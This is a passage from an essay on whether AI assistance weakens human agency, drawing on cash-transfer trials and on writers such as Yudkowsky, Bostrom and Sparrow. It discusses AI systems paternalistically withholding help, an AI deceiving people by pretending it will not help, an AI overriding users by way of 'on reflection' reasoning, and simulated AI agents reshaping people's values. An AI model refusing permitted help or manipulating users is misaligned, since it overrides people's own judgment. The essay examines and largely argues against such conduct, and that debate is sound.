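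Most AI safety research tries to make AI do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this isn't enough, because an AI can change what people intend. They want developers to make preserving long-term human agency a separate goal, with its own penalty for any loss, even if this makes the AI less useful.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) makes the milder suggestion that an AI might preserve users' agency by slowing down, asking for confirmation, offering alternatives or doing less of the task. It also proposes different standards for different products. A scheduling assistant would mainly need the user's consent and a way to undo its actions, while a learning companion would have to show that its users keep their skills.

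Other writers consider a far more powerful AI. In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes two ways strong help could harm people. It could remove the link between their choices and what happens to them, or they could come to trust it so much that they no longer feel pressure to use their own strength.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares chores such as earning the rent to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to a soft body. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he asks whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without such chores. In *Deep Utopia*, he uses the term "post-instrumental" for a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

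### Finished answers and rescue

None of these writers proposes letting people go hungry. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky criticizes the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, because its superintelligent Minds give people whatever they ask for and never tell them to work it out for themselves. But he writes that if people need rescue, you rescue them as fast as possible. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of all the bad things in life might be reason enough to want the world he describes.

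Someone learning fractions needs practice, and giving her the answer deprives her of it. A hungry person learns no useful skill from staying hungry, and a meal gives her strength for the other things she wants to do.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a model that makes this difference more exact. They describe a person's life as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is her resources, s the conditions in her society, c her own characteristics, such as eyesight or leg strength, and f the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is what she manages to do and be. A two-story house, for example, gives her safe shelter while her legs are strong but may be dangerous for her at eighty. Her freedom is the set of lives she could lead by choosing different resources and ways of using them.

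London and Heidari count an AI as a resource, so it belongs in x. If skill belongs in c, an AI that supplies finished answers expands what a student can do while she has it, but may leave her less skilled than practice would have. If it does, and she then loses the AI, she has less freedom than if she had never used it. A malaria drug protects c itself, so a patient keeps the benefit after treatment ends.

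Many requests fall between these cases. A man facing eviction who asks an AI to write to his landlord needs the letter today, and he can learn to write such letters himself once his housing is settled.

### How the premises fare

The cash trials give little support to the claim that help lowers agency. Americans who received $1,000 a month worked somewhat less, while Kenyan villagers who received cash did not. But cash did not clearly make people feel less able to run their lives in the trials that measured this. The evidence against an AI giving finished answers is stronger, though it suggests more clearly that people miss practice than that they give up sooner.

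The best evidence of a lasting loss of agency is that parents offered a negative income tax in Seattle and Denver earned less for decades than parents who weren't. But the random assignment had failed in Seattle, and lower earnings aren't the same as lower agency. Liu and colleagues fear that small losses from daily AI use could build up over years and be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices, but their experiments were too short to show this. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, calls for randomized trials of the behaviors it measures.

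Whether a loss of agency or learning outweighs the benefit of help depends mostly on how large the benefit is. Cash given around the time of a birth nearly halved infant deaths in Siaya, and no cash trial has found a loss of agency that matters nearly as much. A correct answer to a homework problem is worth almost nothing in itself, so even a small loss of learning can outweigh it. But the same calculation may be worth a great deal to a nurse who has to check a dose now.

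The weakest of the five claims is that no other form of help would avoid the loss. Finished answers harmed students' exam results, but an AI that guided students through problems largely avoided that harm. In Manitoba, single mothers worked more when a program gave them more money and let them keep more of their pay.

Liu and colleagues doubt that a tutoring style would be enough. They call such measures "band-aids", because people can always be tempted to hand their work to an AI. A student who gets a hint from one AI can get the answer from another in seconds. Withholding help has the same problem, since a refusal only works if every other AI the student can reach also refuses.

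The last premise is that the helper can tell when the other premises hold. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AIs, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge whether an interaction reduces agency, partly because people can feel in control when they aren't. An AI tutor that works with a student every day could know much more about her than a charity knows about a recipient. It could give her a problem to solve without help every week and see how she does.

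Nobody has shown that an AI can make this judgment well, though. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, performance on three easy problems at the start did not predict who would do badly at the end. Trials estimate average effects, so a helper can't use them to identify which family would be better off without a payment. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the future agency of many people would take a lot of computation. Confidence and plentiful testimony don't guarantee good judgment either. In 1834 Nassau Senior had thousands of witnesses and was sure he could tell when relief was ruining people.

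### If an AI provided everything

The trials may understate how much help from a powerful AI would affect people. They mostly paid modest sums for a few years to people who still needed to earn money, whereas an AI that could do almost anything might meet all of someone's needs for life.

Bostrom cites a prediction that the economist John Maynard Keynes made almost a century ago, that people would scarcely need to work once they were four to eight times richer. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25 percent less. They took most of the gain as higher consumption, partly to keep up with their neighbors. This suggests that people don't easily run out of things to want. But much of the new wealth reached them as higher wages, which gave them a reason to work that they wouldn't have if an AI gave them everything.

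Russell is more worried. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to, and he fears that this knowledge could decay quickly once people no longer need it. He cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures.

A story can illustrate a danger, but it isn't evidence of how likely that danger is. Yudkowsky's example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund is closer to evidence, but he gives no figures and accepts that not every such child turns out badly. Alaska's dividend and the Cherokee casino payments have lasted for decades, but neither is enough to live on. Nobody has data on people who are provided with everything they need for life and know that their work isn't needed.

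Even if Russell is right, withholding income would be an odd remedy. In the future Bostrom describes, people may still want more money, but hardly anyone will hire them because AI does almost every job better and more cheaply. Refusing to support them would therefore push few of them into work.

People would need something worth doing for its own sake. Bostrom suggests "artificial purpose" and gives golf as an example. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she has adopted the goal of getting it there with a club. People could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from an AI.

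Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains why this may not satisfy everyone. Bostrom distinguishes the "shallow redundancy" of losing one's job from "deep redundancy", in which even exercise and study are pointless because machines can condition our bodies while we sleep and put knowledge directly into our brains. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and nobody in such a world would need to. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh great pleasure and beauty against lost meaning. Data on how people spend $1,000 a month can't settle that question.

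The golfer also chose her own handicap. If an AI refused to help so that she would have to struggle, she would know it could step in at any time. Yudkowsky considers having the AI pretend it won't help when things get bad, and then help anyway. He notes that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

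### Help that leaves people more to do

A capable AI could also do less harm than the programs in the trials, because it could fit its help to each person. A charity usually has to give everyone in a group the same thing. An AI could let each person choose, so one woman might take a lump sum for a shop and another a monthly payment. It could teach a baker to keep his own accounts, or keep them for him if he hates bookkeeping.

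More generous help can even leave people with more control. In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI wants you to end up with at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, gives you $250, and leaves. It would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing, so your work left you no richer, even though the AI seemed to interfere very little. If a different AI gave you $1 million whatever you were going to do, anything you earned would add to your total.

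| What you would earn | Total with the top-up | Total with a flat $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, your total is the same whatever you do. The take-back rate is 100 percent, as it was for the laborers of Coggeshall, except that the AI applies it in advance. With the flat gift, each dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total, so Yudkowsky argues that the larger gift constrains you less.

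He then points out that the second AI might have given you $1 million because it had predicted your earnings and wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750. The money and your work would be the same, but the AI would again have fixed the outcome, so your freedom would seem to depend on how the AI reached its decision. A reader of the essay suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Economists ask the same question when they measure a take-back rate.

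Yudkowsky himself proposes that an AI give people a world with better rules and then stop intervening. People know that gravity applies without exception, so they learn how it works and use it instead of praying to it to spare their airplanes. A rule that anyone who falls ill gets treatment could work the same way, because people could plan around it without having to please anyone. Another reader objected that the improved rules might be so complicated that only an intelligent agent could run them, which would still leave people living under that agent.

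*Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* argues that a good future should leave people with real decisions to make and the chance to get them wrong. Relieving hunger and illness is compatible with that. A woman who knows her children will eat can still lose her shop or choose the wrong business partner.

### Who pays for a mistake

A helper can make a mistake by giving help that weakens someone or by withholding help that would have done her good. The recipient suffers most of the harm from either mistake, so the helper loses little by being overconfident.

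How sure the helper should be depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a probability p that the help would do net harm of size H, and otherwise it would bring a net benefit of size B. Withholding is the better choice only if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means that

p > B / (B + H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished homework answer will leave a student either 1 unit better off, because it saves her time, or 5 units worse off overall, because she misses practice she needed. The AI should then refuse if it thinks the chance of harm is above about 17 percent. If a medicine will leave a sick man either 100 units better off or 5 units worse off overall, the AI should refuse only if it is more than 95 percent sure of the harm.

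Mistakenly withholding help can also be harder to see than mistakenly giving it. Neighbors notice when a man stops working after he gets a payment, but not when someone never starts a business for lack of money. After the 2025 aid cuts, even deaths were hard to count. An AI that corrected only the mistakes it could see would withhold help too often.

Whether the helper can undo a mistake also matters. A tutor that has given too many answers can switch to hints the next week, but if a child dies because help was withheld, the mistake is permanent. This favors giving help when lives are at stake, though a helper can't always stop safely later, as the young Americans who lost disability benefits at 18 discovered. Giving answers could also do damage that is hard to undo if Liu and colleagues are right that skills erode too slowly for anyone to notice. A popular AI would repeat any such mistake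 with millions of people at once.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer this view, because it earns money when people use its models, but the downside of refusing is real whatever the company's motives are.

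### Whether consent settles the matter

An AI can avoid most of these judgments by letting recipients decide. Askell and colleagues say that reliance on an AI is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, in which case the AI should supply it. If they have said they want to improve, the AI has reason to teach them. London and Heidari similarly hold that real assistance advances a person's own plans, and that help that ignores those plans can become unjustified paternalism.

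Consent can settle most cases in which an AI might withhold finished answers. The AI can tell a student that people who copy answers may do worse when they work alone, and ask which kind of help she wants. She could also tell it on Monday to refuse her requests for answers until Friday's exam, even if she begs. The AI would still be withholding help, but she would have chosen that herself.

Consent is weaker protection if the AI has shaped what people want. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, AI agents drastically changed the values of simulated people, even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. These simple models show that such a change is possible, but not that it happens to real users. *HumanAgencyBench* notes that some users may prefer assistants that score lower on supporting agency, and argues that a thumbs-up from users is too simple a measure of benefit.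 But those users may have good reasons for that preference, such as wanting to spend the evening with their children.

Children can't always judge what they will need later, which is why Russell's shoelace example is about a child. Consent also can't settle a case in which someone else would be harmed. A doctor may be content to lose her skill at spotting adenomas, but her patients will suffer if the software fails.

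An AI could also use the phrase "on reflection" as a loophole, overruling what someone wants now in favor of what it decides she would want after reflection, and still calling this respect for her wishes. The risk is greater if the AI only has to predict her answer than if it has to ask her. When a hungry adult asks for food, refusing for her own good means overriding her judgment about her own life, and the trials don't come close to providing the evidence needed to justify that.

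### Depending on a kind master

Some philosophers would object to dependence on a powerful AI even if it made everyone more active. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a pet with a kind owner is still not free. The paper starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets.

He relies on Philip Pettit's version of republicanism, a political theory in which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful agent to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A government can avoid dominating its citizens if they can effectively contest its decisions.

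Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would be a dictator even if it interfered only for our good. He doesn't think having it carry out whatever people decided after public debate would solve this, because citizens can ultimately overthrow a government but could not overthrow a superintelligence. Nor is he satisfied by a promise that the AI would never want to harm us, since it still could if it wanted to. He thinks freedom would require making it impossible for the AI to want to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could do this. He concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that might create a superintelligence.

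Anyone who thinks freedom is only the absence of actual interference can reject this argument, because on that view a reliable helper doesn't reduce the freedom of the people who rely on it.

Measuring hours worked could not settle the disagreement. Two villages could receive the same monthly payment, one through a legal right that the villagers can enforce in court, the other from a rich man who can stop paying whenever he likes. People in both might work the same hours, open the same number of shops and report being equally happy, but only in the second village would they be under someone's power. In December 2024, a decision in Washington could already have cut off a Ugandan's HIV drugs, though nothing about her working life would have shown it. Long hours could even be a symptom of domination, since Sparrow expects people to work to please a superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to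 please their owners.

But the republican objection doesn't support withholding help. An AI that withholds food from someone for her own good keeps all its power over her, and uses it to decide what is good for her without her agreement. If Sparrow is right, people need limits on what the AI can do, or help they are entitled to and the AI can't take back.
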